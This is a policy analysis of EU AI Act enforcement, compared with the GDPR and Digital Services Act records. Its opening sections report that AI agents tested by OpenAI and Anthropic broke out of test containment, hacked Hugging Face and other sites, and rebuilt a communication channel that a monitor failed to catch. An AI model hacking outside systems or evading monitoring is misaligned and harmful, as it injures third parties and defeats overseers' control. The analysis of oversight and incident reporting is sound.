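Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, and that companies have criticised the confusion.

The Act does not set a deadline in days for reporting serious incidents, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* and The Next Web describe parts of the timetable.

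| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, not when the incident happens. If OpenAI learned this only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, it had until 21 July to report, the same day it disclosed the incident publicly. The company must then update the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

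Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta argue that the definition of a serious incident may not cover it, because it led to no injury, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the stolen datasets included personal data about Europeans, the Commission could argue that the incident led to a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

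OpenAI did report it. But on 18 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent no formal report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). According to Euractiv, OpenAI had not reported the German website either.

Other outlets say that OpenAI had reported the website incident. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned an incident report from OpenAI, which The Next Web, relying on Reuters, took to be about the website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says only that the Commission had received a report from the company. Euractiv is probably right, since it wrote later and distinguished between the incidents. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Some doubt remains because the Commission has not published any of these reports.

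OpenAI has not publicly explained the difference. Euractiv suspects that the company interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly, and the facts fit that. The agents broke into Hugging Face and took data and credentials, and the company called the police. On the German website, they stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The researchers who discovered the RubyGems case said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

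The narrow reading is defensible. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the website case with each part of the definition and finds no clear match. Even if the agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a failed attempt is a near miss, and the Act does not require companies to report those. The Code only requires them to consider near misses internally, for example when deciding whether their safety framework still works.

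A cautious company would probably have reported all three incidents anyway. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and if the Office first learns of an incident from the press, the company can expect harder questions about the next one. Regnier warned in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

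GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases. Küsters suggests the Commission could clarify the rules for incidents before release through the Code or new guidance, which would be much quicker than amending the Act. Neither change would help when a company fails to notice what its agents are doing, as OpenAI apparently did for a long time with the German website.

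### Which duties the companies may have breached

| Duty | What the Commission would have to show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The company missed an obvious danger, or knew of it and did too little | Safety framework, model reports, alerts from earlier tests, staff messages |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Security around the test was inadequate | Settings of the test environment, access logs, outside reviews |
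| Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods | Competent testers would not have run the test this way | Test plans, practice at other laboratories |
| Report serious incidents | The incident was serious, and the report came late, incomplete or not at all | A timeline of who knew what, damage assessments from the victims |
| Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | The unreleased model met the conditions and the company gave no notice in time | Records of training computation |
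| Answer requests correctly | An answer was false, incomplete or misleading | Comparison with logs and outside investigations |

Risk assessment is the most promising basis for a case. The systemic risks that companies are expected to assess under the Code include losing control of a model and enabling cyberattacks. An escape is good evidence that the assessment or the safeguards were flawed, but it is not proof, because a careful company can still be unlucky. The Commission would also have to show negligence, which depends on what the company knew beforehand.

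OpenAI's own account may hurt its case here. At a security conference in August, two of its employees said that the company had found and shut down a channel through which agents were sharing their results, but that a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. According to Küsters, who analysed the talk, the monitoring system designed for such behaviour did not catch it, and an unrelated outage revealed it. After the first discovery, OpenAI could hardly say it had no warning. Its best reply would be that it had acted on the warning, and that nobody had seen agents recover in this way before.

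Anthropic's position is different if it really discovered its incidents only by looking back through old test runs, because it could then say that it had not known about them at the time. The Commission would answer that a company testing models for their hacking skills should notice when one of them hacks a real organisation.

The security duty is less suitable because it is mainly meant to prevent people from stealing or tampering with a model, and nobody stole the models in these incidents. But the preamble also mentions the "circumvention of safety measures", so the Commission could try to apply the duty to a failure of containment.

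OpenAI and Anthropic were doing the evaluation that Article 55 requires when they tested whether their models could carry out cyberattacks. A fine that seemed to punish such tests could lead companies to test less or look less closely at the results. The Commission would do better to object to how the companies contained their agents than to their decision to test them without filters.

The Commission could easily prove a breach of the notification duty from computing records. OpenAI might argue that the duty cannot apply to a research model it never meant to sell. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI notified it of that model.

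Much of the evidence is already public. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate it. Anthropic published a report on its own incidents. Under the Code, a report is not an admission, but that does not stop the Commission from using the facts in it. If the Commission relied heavily on these voluntary disclosures, other companies might publish less after the next incident.

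### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already applied to new models, but Article 101, which sets out the fines, did not yet apply. Under Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a penalty may not be heavier than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The EU courts apply this principle in competition cases. A company could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for a breach that ended in July 2026.

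The Commission probably cannot answer this objection just by saying that the Act gave everyone notice of the fines in 2024, because the legislature deliberately delayed the power to fine. The Commission's guidelines also suggest that it will mainly fine breaches that continued after enforcement began.

The Commission would therefore need to show that a breach continued into August. It can use the July break-in as evidence that OpenAI's risk assessment was poor, then ask whether OpenAI had corrected it by 2 August. Answers to the November questions about changes in safety practice would help establish this. According to the unsigned article, Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. If so, it could argue that its containment problem had ended before the Commission's powers began. A breach that lasted only a few weeks into August would justify a smaller fine than one that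 continued for months.

The timing is better for the Commission on the failure to report. A company that should have reported an incident remains in breach until it does so, and OpenAI had still not reported the RubyGems incident by mid-September. But that incident caused little or no known harm, so the Commission would struggle to show it was serious. The Hugging Face break-in did real damage to another company, but OpenAI reported it, and it was over before August.

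Despite these limits on fines, the Commission can still order a company to reduce a current risk, no matter when it arose, provided the AI Office has first evaluated the model. It can also fine either company for a false or incomplete answer to the October and November requests. OpenAI and Anthropic might object that questions about exempt tests are not necessary for assessing compliance. They would probably lose, because the Commission cannot decide whether a test was exempt without knowing which models took part, when the company released them and what the agents did.

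## What the GDPR record shows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Authorities have used it against most of the largest technology companies. National authorities enforce the GDPR, whereas the European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on models, so some of the GDPR's delays should not recur under the AI Act, though others very likely will.

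### How authorities share a case

Each member state has its own data protection authority. When a company handles personal data in several countries, the authority of the country where it has its main EU base takes the lead. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the cases against Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, which all have their EU base in Dublin. Luxembourg's authority leads those against Amazon.

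A disputed case goes through five steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority cannot resolve the objections, it refers them to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit.
4. The Board decides the disputed points, and the lead authority has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's.
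5. The company can appeal to the national courts.

A company without a main base in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it.

### The first large fines

The table shows the first large cases. The times run from the first complaint or, in the two Irish cases, from the opening of the inquiry.

| Company | Authority | Start | Decision | Time taken | Fine | What happened next |
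|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France | May 2018 | January 2019 | 8 months | €50 million | Court upheld it in 2020 |
| Twitter | Ireland | January 2019 | December 2020 | almost 23 months | €450,000 | Twitter paid |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | May 2018 | July 2021 | about 38 months | €746 million | Court annulled it in 2026 |
| WhatsApp | Ireland | December 2018 | August 2021 | about 32 months | €225 million | Still under appeal in April 2026 |

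The Google and Amazon cases both go back to the GDPR's first days. Two campaign groups filed complaints in France against Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon and LinkedIn on 25 and 28 May 2018, according to Bird & Bird's *First French GDPR sanction*.

The French authority could act quickly against Google because it did not have to wait for Ireland. According to its own account, in the EDPB's *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), Google's Irish office had no power to decide how the company used the data in question. Google therefore had no main EU base for this purpose and no lead authority. The evidence was also easy to collect. Officials looked online at what a user sees when creating a Google account on an Android phone, and found that some important information was five or six clicks away. Evidence of a missing training summary under the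 AI Act would be similarly easy to collect.

The Twitter case was much smaller. A software bug had made some users' private accounts public, but the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company ('TIC')* (2020) examined only whether Twitter had reported the problem within 72 hours and documented it properly. Even so, the inquiry took almost two years. Twitter's Irish company said it had learned of the breach on 7 January 2019 and reported it the next day. The authority replied that the company should have known by 3 January at the latest, when its American parent recognised the problem, and did not accept the Christmas holidays as an excuse for an earlier delay. AI providers may face the same argument over incident reports, since the deadlines in the Code of Practice also start when the company learns of its model's involvement.

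Ireland imposed only €875,000 in GDPR fines during the law's first three years, and just over half of that was Twitter's.

### Where the cases stalled

In both Irish cases, more time passed before other authorities saw a draft than after. Ireland took 16 months to write its draft decision on Twitter and about two years on WhatsApp. Objections, talks and the Board's ruling then added six and a half months for Twitter and about eight for WhatsApp. So disagreement among authorities explains roughly a quarter of the total time, or slightly more.

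The disagreement also led to larger fines. Austria, Germany and Italy objected that Ireland's proposed Twitter fine of €135,000 to €275,000 was too small to deter anyone, according to Hunton's *Irish DPA Issues €450,000 Fine Against Twitter for Data Breach*. The Board told Ireland to raise it, and the final fine was €450,000. For WhatsApp, Ireland had proposed €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight authorities objected, and the Board gave Ireland a "clear instruction" to increase the fine, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's summary, *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*. The final fine of €225 million was more than four times the top of the proposed range.

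Objections about the scope of a case were harder to resolve. Several authorities thought Ireland should have investigated whether Twitter had also broken other rules, but the Board could not tell from the facts in the draft whether it had. Ireland had finished investigating by the time these authorities could formally object.

In December 2022 the Board went further and ordered Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The Irish regulator sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order an investigation. The General Court dismissed the case two years later, in January 2025, as the regulator's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) recounts.

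### Larger fines, almost none of them collected

In May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China. These fines were far larger than the one in the Twitter case, but the investigations had not become faster. The Irish authority's inquiry numbers appear to contain the year and month of opening. If so, the Meta case took about 33 months and the TikTok case about 43. Two other inquiries into Meta took more than six years, from autumn 2018 to December 2024, and ended in a €251 million fine.

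The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists no new fines for 2026 up to 20 April. It gives a total of €4.04 billion since 2020, of which the authority had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. A single Meta fine from 2022 accounts for €17 million of the amount collected. Of the 13 entries for large technology companies, 11 were under appeal, and they made up more than 99% of the total.

Irish law explains much of this. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and if the company appeals, the authority must wait for the outcome before collecting.

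Appeals can also go years without settling anything. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in the General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022 because it thought WhatsApp could sue only in Ireland. In February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR*, press release, 2026). By then, four and a half years after the fine, the EU courts had not yet considered whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

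Amazon's appeal ended on 12 March 2026, when Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled its €746 million fine, which Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) called a record. The CNPD (2026), Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the court agreed with nearly all of its analysis of Amazon's advertising. The court annulled the fine because the authority had not examined whether Amazon was at least negligent. The Court of Justice had held, after the authority's 2021 decision, that GDPR fines require fault. According to Luxtoday's *Court overturns record fine for Amazon* (2026), the judges objected to an almost automatic fine. The authority now has to reassess the matter.

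The European Commission is less likely to make this mistake, because Article 101 of the AI Act expressly requires intent or negligence. Even without the fine, the case led Amazon to change its practices, which it did to comply with the authority's order before the court's hearing.

TikTok did somewhat worse in court. In June 2026 the Irish High Court rejected most of the company's arguments and upheld the finding that it had broken the rules on data transfers, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*. But the court told the authority to reconsider the measures it had imposed, Halpin reports in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*. At the end of June the authority was still deciding whether to pursue new sanctions.

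### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, showed that a regulator can act quickly against an AI company and still lose the case. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

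The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) gives the later history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban but orders changes, including a public information campaign |
| 26 January 2024 | It sends OpenAI its formal allegations |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month media campaign |
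| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine if OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full amount |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |

The Garante had found that OpenAI trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, explained too little to users, did not check their ages, failed to notify it of the data breach, and did not run the first information campaign. The decision, which the Garante announced on 20 December 2024, imposed the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

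The court did not examine these findings. It held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when OpenAI gained a recognised EU base. The Garante had sent Ireland the files on continuing breaches but kept those on breaches it considered complete before that date. It argued that the law at the time of a breach determines which authority is competent.

The judge relied on a 2019 opinion in which the Board advised that a pending case should move to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Board said the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the Garante read as excluding completed ones. The judge thought "mainly" implied that completed breaches were covered too. She also saw a practical difficulty in the Garante's approach, because a court would have to decide what kind of breach had occurred before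 it knew whether the authority could hear the case. Authorities in other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). PPC Land regards the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness. A company under investigation in one country can move the case to another by establishing itself there. In March 2026 the Garante said that it needed to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had by then published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, and the only fine issued had been annulled.

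A model provider cannot move a case under the AI Act in this way, because the Commission is the only enforcer wherever the company is based. But a court could still annul a fine over a preliminary question without considering whether the model was safe. The exemption for models still in testing and the later deadline for older models both raise such questions.

The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Irish authority got similar results without fines. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X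 agreed the next month to end that use permanently. In 2025 the authority opened a formal inquiry into X's AI training. As of April 2026, its list of fines included no decision from that inquiry.

These results suggest that the Commission may change providers' behaviour sooner through talks and orders than through fines.

### Would a single enforcer have been faster?

Under the AI Act, no other authority can object to the Commission's decision. In the Twitter and WhatsApp cases, this rule would have saved six to eight months, though it would not have shortened Ireland's investigations, which took much longer. It would also have prevented the dispute over who could fine OpenAI, Ireland's lawsuit against the Board, and WhatsApp's need to fight the same fine in two court systems.

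If other national authorities had been unable to object, the Irish data protection authority's draft decisions would have been final, and Twitter and WhatsApp would have paid far less. If the Commission is lenient with a model provider, no national authority can make it raise the fine.

The EU has tried to speed up the national system. The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), now Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision after confirming that it is responsible for the case. The authority can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months.

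The regulation also involves the other authorities earlier. Within three months, the lead authority must send them a summary of the main facts, the legal issues and the planned scope of the investigation. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the Board decides the scope before the investigation goes further. This could prevent a repeat of the Twitter case, in which objections about scope came too late.

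The draft decision in the Twitter case would have missed the 15-month limit by about a month, and the one in the WhatsApp case would have needed the extension. But a late decision is still valid, so pressure to meet the limits comes mainly from complainants and other authorities. A complainant can use a missed deadline to argue in court that the authority has failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country. The rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*. From then on, national privacy authorities will have a deadline for a draft decision, but the Commission will have none for its cases against model providers.

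### Money and staff

A shortage of money explains less of the GDPR enforcement record than it seems to, at least in Ireland. The Irish authority received €29.12 million in 2025 and had 295 employees at the end of the year. It took in 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and completed four large inquiries, of which only the TikTok case concerned a large technology company.

Yet the Data Protection Commission's *Appropriation Account 2024*, which it submitted to the state auditor, shows that it had €8.724 million left to hand back, roughly 30% of that year's budget. A bigger budget would not have helped much that year unless the authority could also have spent it, for example by hiring investigators quickly enough.

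The AI Office supervises fewer companies and does not have to answer thousands of individual complaints about models, but it is short of people who can evaluate the models. Central enforcement brings these experts together but does not increase their number.

### Rights and litigation

The AI Act keeps most of the procedural steps that slow GDPR cases, such as preliminary findings and access to the file. Larger fines make companies more willing to contest each one, and all the leading AI developers can afford to.

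The AI Act's main improvement on the GDPR is that a provider has to pay or guarantee a fine while it sues, much as the Rome court required of OpenAI. An appeal would therefore not leave the Commission in the position of Ireland, which has billions of euros in fines and almost nothing to secure them. The provider can also challenge the whole decision in a single court, whereas Irish judges are still working out what kind of appeal a company can bring against a GDPR fine. LinkedIn raised that question in its case, and in October 2025 the High Court refused to let Meta argue the same points in two of its appeals.

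Orders to change a product are less secure, and a court may suspend them during an appeal. Ireland's data protection regulator ordered TikTok to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of employees and spending billions of dollars, and that it could not undo these steps if it later won. In November 2025 the court suspended the order, on condition that TikTok gave its users more information about the transfers and helped get the appeal heard quickly. The Supreme Court left the suspension in place in April 2026, according to Echo Live's *Supreme Court rules in favour of TikTok over Data Protection watchdog claim*.

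The EU courts can also suspend an order under the AI Act while a case is pending. A developer that had to withdraw its main model from the EU would have a much better chance of showing serious and irreparable damage than one that only had to pay a fine.

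## What the Digital Services Act record shows

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for the AI Act's rules on models, because the Commission itself enforces it against platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure is also similar. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes requests for information, an investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, which can include a fine and orders to change practices. A company can avoid the final decision by agreeing to binding commitments.

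The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025 and two more by early December 2026. The three fines total €870 million. Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible for both this law and the AI Act, and the teams that enforce them belong to the same department, so the AI Office will probably copy much of what the Digital Services Act team has done.

### Differences between the two laws

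The largest platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision, a source of income the AI Office does not have. The fee came to about €58 million, according to Euronews (2025), and the Commission hired 51 people to work on the Digital Services Act in 2024.

Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the General Court ruled for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake. Model providers could cite this judgment if they challenge the legal basis of the Commission's interim measures.

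The Commission has more power to remove a model than to ban a platform. Peers notes that a platform ban has a very high threshold and needs a court's involvement, whereas Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission withdraw a model on its own.

The Commission also gets less help finding evidence about AI models than about online platforms. Its case against Meta over scam advertisements drew on complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities had passed on. The AI Office's public complaint tool excludes the main duties of model providers, so the Commission will have to find more of the evidence itself.

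### Three fines

The month counts below are calculated from the date of each public step in the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines).

| Company | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Amount | Months from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | 23.5 |
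| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | 19 |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | 28 |

The cases took just under two years on average. The Commission opened the Temu case last and finished it fastest. This suggests that its officials were learning, although the Temu decision also covered less than the AliExpress one.

In all three cases, the Commission dealt with its allegations separately. It fined Temu only for a poor risk assessment, and almost six months later, on 17 November 2026, it issued new preliminary findings on how Temu limits the risks (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). It settled most of its concerns about AliExpress through commitments and fined the company for the rest. The X decision covered the "verified" badge, the advertising archive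 and access for researchers, but not the spread of illegal content. The AI Office could do the same, starting with the allegation easiest to prove and leaving the others for later.

The fines on Temu and AliExpress are the more useful precedents, because providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. When an independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child.

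AliExpress overstated how well it detected illegal products and did not realistically assess whether it had enough staff to review them, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress measured the success of its moderation with a single indicator, which did not show whether banned products came back in a slightly different form. In its own tests, the Commission found many illegal products still on sale.

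A model report could have the same faults. A developer might cite general research on chemical weapons without testing its own model, or count how many dangerous requests its filter blocks without checking whether users can get the same answer by rephrasing a request. The AI Office could test for the second fault through the public version of the model, much as the Commission bought toys from Temu. The office would need the developer's cooperation to test the model without its filters.

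The Commission called the failure to assess risks properly "particularly serious" in both cases. If it takes the same view under the AI Act, it will fine a provider more for a poor risk assessment than for a missing document.

### The fines as a share of turnover

| Company | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of the 6% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | roughly 3% to 6% | roughly half or more |
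| Temu | €200 million | about 0.4% | about 7% |
| AliExpress | €550 million | about 0.4% | about 7% |

The Temu figure comes from The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys*, which compares the fine with the revenue of the whole group, PDD Holdings. AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, which had revenue of about $137 billion (€128 billion) in the year to March 2025. The Commission probably used a later year for the cap, but this would hardly change the percentage.

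X's turnover is harder to establish. The Commission noted that the three fines together came to less than 6% of turnover, so it must have used a figure of more than €2 billion. Twitter, as X was then called, had revenue of about $5.1 billion (€4.3 billion) in 2021, its last full year as a listed company, and lost many advertisers after Musk bought it. The fines therefore probably totalled between 3% and 6% of X's own sales. The total could have been much higher, because the Commission applies the cap to each infringement separately.

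X's fine was the smallest, but it was probably the heaviest relative to the size of the business that broke the rules. It looks light only when compared with all of Musk's companies combined. Two cases are too few to tell whether the similar percentages for Temu and AliExpress reflect an undisclosed formula, and the cases also differ because the Commission found more infringements at AliExpress.

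The Commission lowered both X's and AliExpress's fines because the Digital Services Act was new, even though AliExpress had been subject to it for almost three years by the time of the decision. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, infers that later fines could be higher. A model provider fined in 2028 could still ask for the same reduction.

### Cases that ended in commitments

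| Company | Subject | Case opened | Commitments became binding | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Rewards in the TikTok Lite app | 22 April 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 3.5 |
| AliExpress | Reporting of illegal products, advertising transparency and other duties | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok | Advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 21.5 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions | 30 April 2024 | 30 November 2026 | 31 |

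The European Commission's settlements with Meta over reporting illegal content and with TikTok over its advertising archive took about as long as a fine, or longer. Meta's came 13 months after the preliminary findings, and the company has another four months to carry out its commitments, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

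The quickest settlement concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened the case and announced on the same day that it intended to impose interim measures. Two days later TikTok suspended the rewards, and in August it promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, which closed the case (Cullen International (2024)). The company could give up one feature of a minor app without much loss. An AI developer would be less willing to give up its main model, but it might quickly suspend a risky feature or a type of test if the Commission threatened to act.

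The Commission can still fine a company that has made commitments. Jahangir reports that the Commission found AliExpress's commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification, and a year later it fined the company over matters they did not cover. If the AI Office accepts commitments from a model provider, it should ask for measurable targets and outside verification from the start.

### Cases still open

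The Commission opened one case against Meta on 30 April 2024 and another in May. It issued preliminary findings in October 2025, in April and July 2026, and on 3 December 2026. The December findings concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accuses Meta of failing to analyse common tactics, such as fake videos of public figures recommending investments, and of doing too little to detect the accounts behind them. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

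These findings came 31 months after the case opened, longer than any of the three fined companies waited for a final decision. Meta can now read the file and reply, so a fine over scams is unlikely until well into 2027.

The Commission has sent TikTok five sets of preliminary findings since May 2025, most recently on 6 November 2026, and TikTok has settled only one of the disputes. The Commission also has open cases against Shein, Snapchat, Booking.com and several pornography sites.

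The most relevant open case for AI concerns Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. By early November it had listed no preliminary findings, although the harm was grave and easy to document.

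Most companies that receive requests for information never face proceedings. In 2024 the Commission sent about 100 requests and opened nine proceedings, according to Euronews. Amazon, Apple and Google have each received several requests, but the Commission has not opened proceedings against them. Most of the more than 30 companies that received the AI Office's letters in August 2026 will probably not face proceedings either.

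### After the decision

A fined platform must submit an action plan for correcting the breach. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities, has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide. Some of the measures in X's plan had seemed insufficient to the Board, but the Commission accepted the plan on 15 July 2026, after X clarified it. This was more than seven months after the fine. Temu's plan took five months. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its own.

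The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for models. The Commission would have to request changes under Article 93, which it can do before, during or after a case about a fine, so in theory it could correct a dangerous practice sooner than it corrected X's advertising archive.

All three companies have contested their fines or said they would:

- **X** has three cases pending in the General Court, described earlier.
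- **Temu's** owners, PDD Holdings and Whaleco Technology, have also sued, as Tar and Crofts (2026), in *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*, reported in August.
- **AliExpress** announced that it would appeal, according to DW. Its deadline was around the end of September, but it is unclear whether the company met it.

No court has yet ruled on a fine under the Digital Services Act. Courts have ruled on whether the law's strictest rules apply to particular companies, and so far the Commission has won. Zalando lost its challenge in September 2025, more than two years after the Commission designated it as subject to those rules. Amazon also lost, and both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice. Stripchat, a pornography site, lost in October 2026.

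Amazon obtained a court order that suspended its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the order. A developer that disputes its model's classification as one with systemic risk will therefore probably have to comply with the extra duties while it waits for a judgment.

### Pressure from the United States

American officials have attacked the Digital Services Act as censorship. *Trump Administration Locks Arms With Musk's X Against EU Tech Enforcement* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that on the day of the X fine, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on "American tech platforms and the American people", and other officials hinted at a response.

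Within three weeks the US government had gone further. Its trade representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against hate speech and disinformation.

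By late August 2026 the US government had asked the General Court for permission to support X in its appeal (Crofts (2026), in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*). The Justice Department announced the move on 24 September and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make its own laws, and that the case would not affect talks on American tariffs (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

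The court may refuse the request. In 2017 it refused to let the United States support Apple in a dispute over Irish taxes because the government had not shown a direct interest in the result. The Court of Justice agreed with that decision. Even if the judges admit the US government this time, it can only support X's case.

### Did the pressure delay or soften decisions?

The X case gives the most reason to think so. Nearly 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. During that time, Donald Trump won the US presidential election with Musk's support. The day before the fine, Bloomberg wrote in *EU Probe of Musk’s X Tests Bloc’s Digital Clout in Trump Era* (2025) that the case had "dragged on" for almost two years.

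The fine was also smaller than many had predicted. The Conference Board's *Policy Alert* (April 2025) cited reports that a fine under the Digital Services Act could soon exceed $1 billion. The actual fine was about $140 million, which Bloomberg called lower than expected. The Commission could have tried to count the turnover of Musk's other companies when it calculated the fine, but it did not.

Other evidence weakens this explanation. The American government had little reason to protect AliExpress, yet AliExpress waited longer for its decision than X did. TikTok's oldest case has lasted almost three years. The Commission's first fine under the law was against X, whose owner is one of the best-connected businessmen in Washington. Seven weeks later it opened the Grok investigation, and it has kept issuing findings against Meta. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told the European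 Parliament that the Commission was pursuing its open cases "as a matter of priority".

The reports of a $1 billion fine may have been wrong, or may have included allegations that the Commission has yet to decide. The fine the Commission imposed was large as a share of X's own sales.

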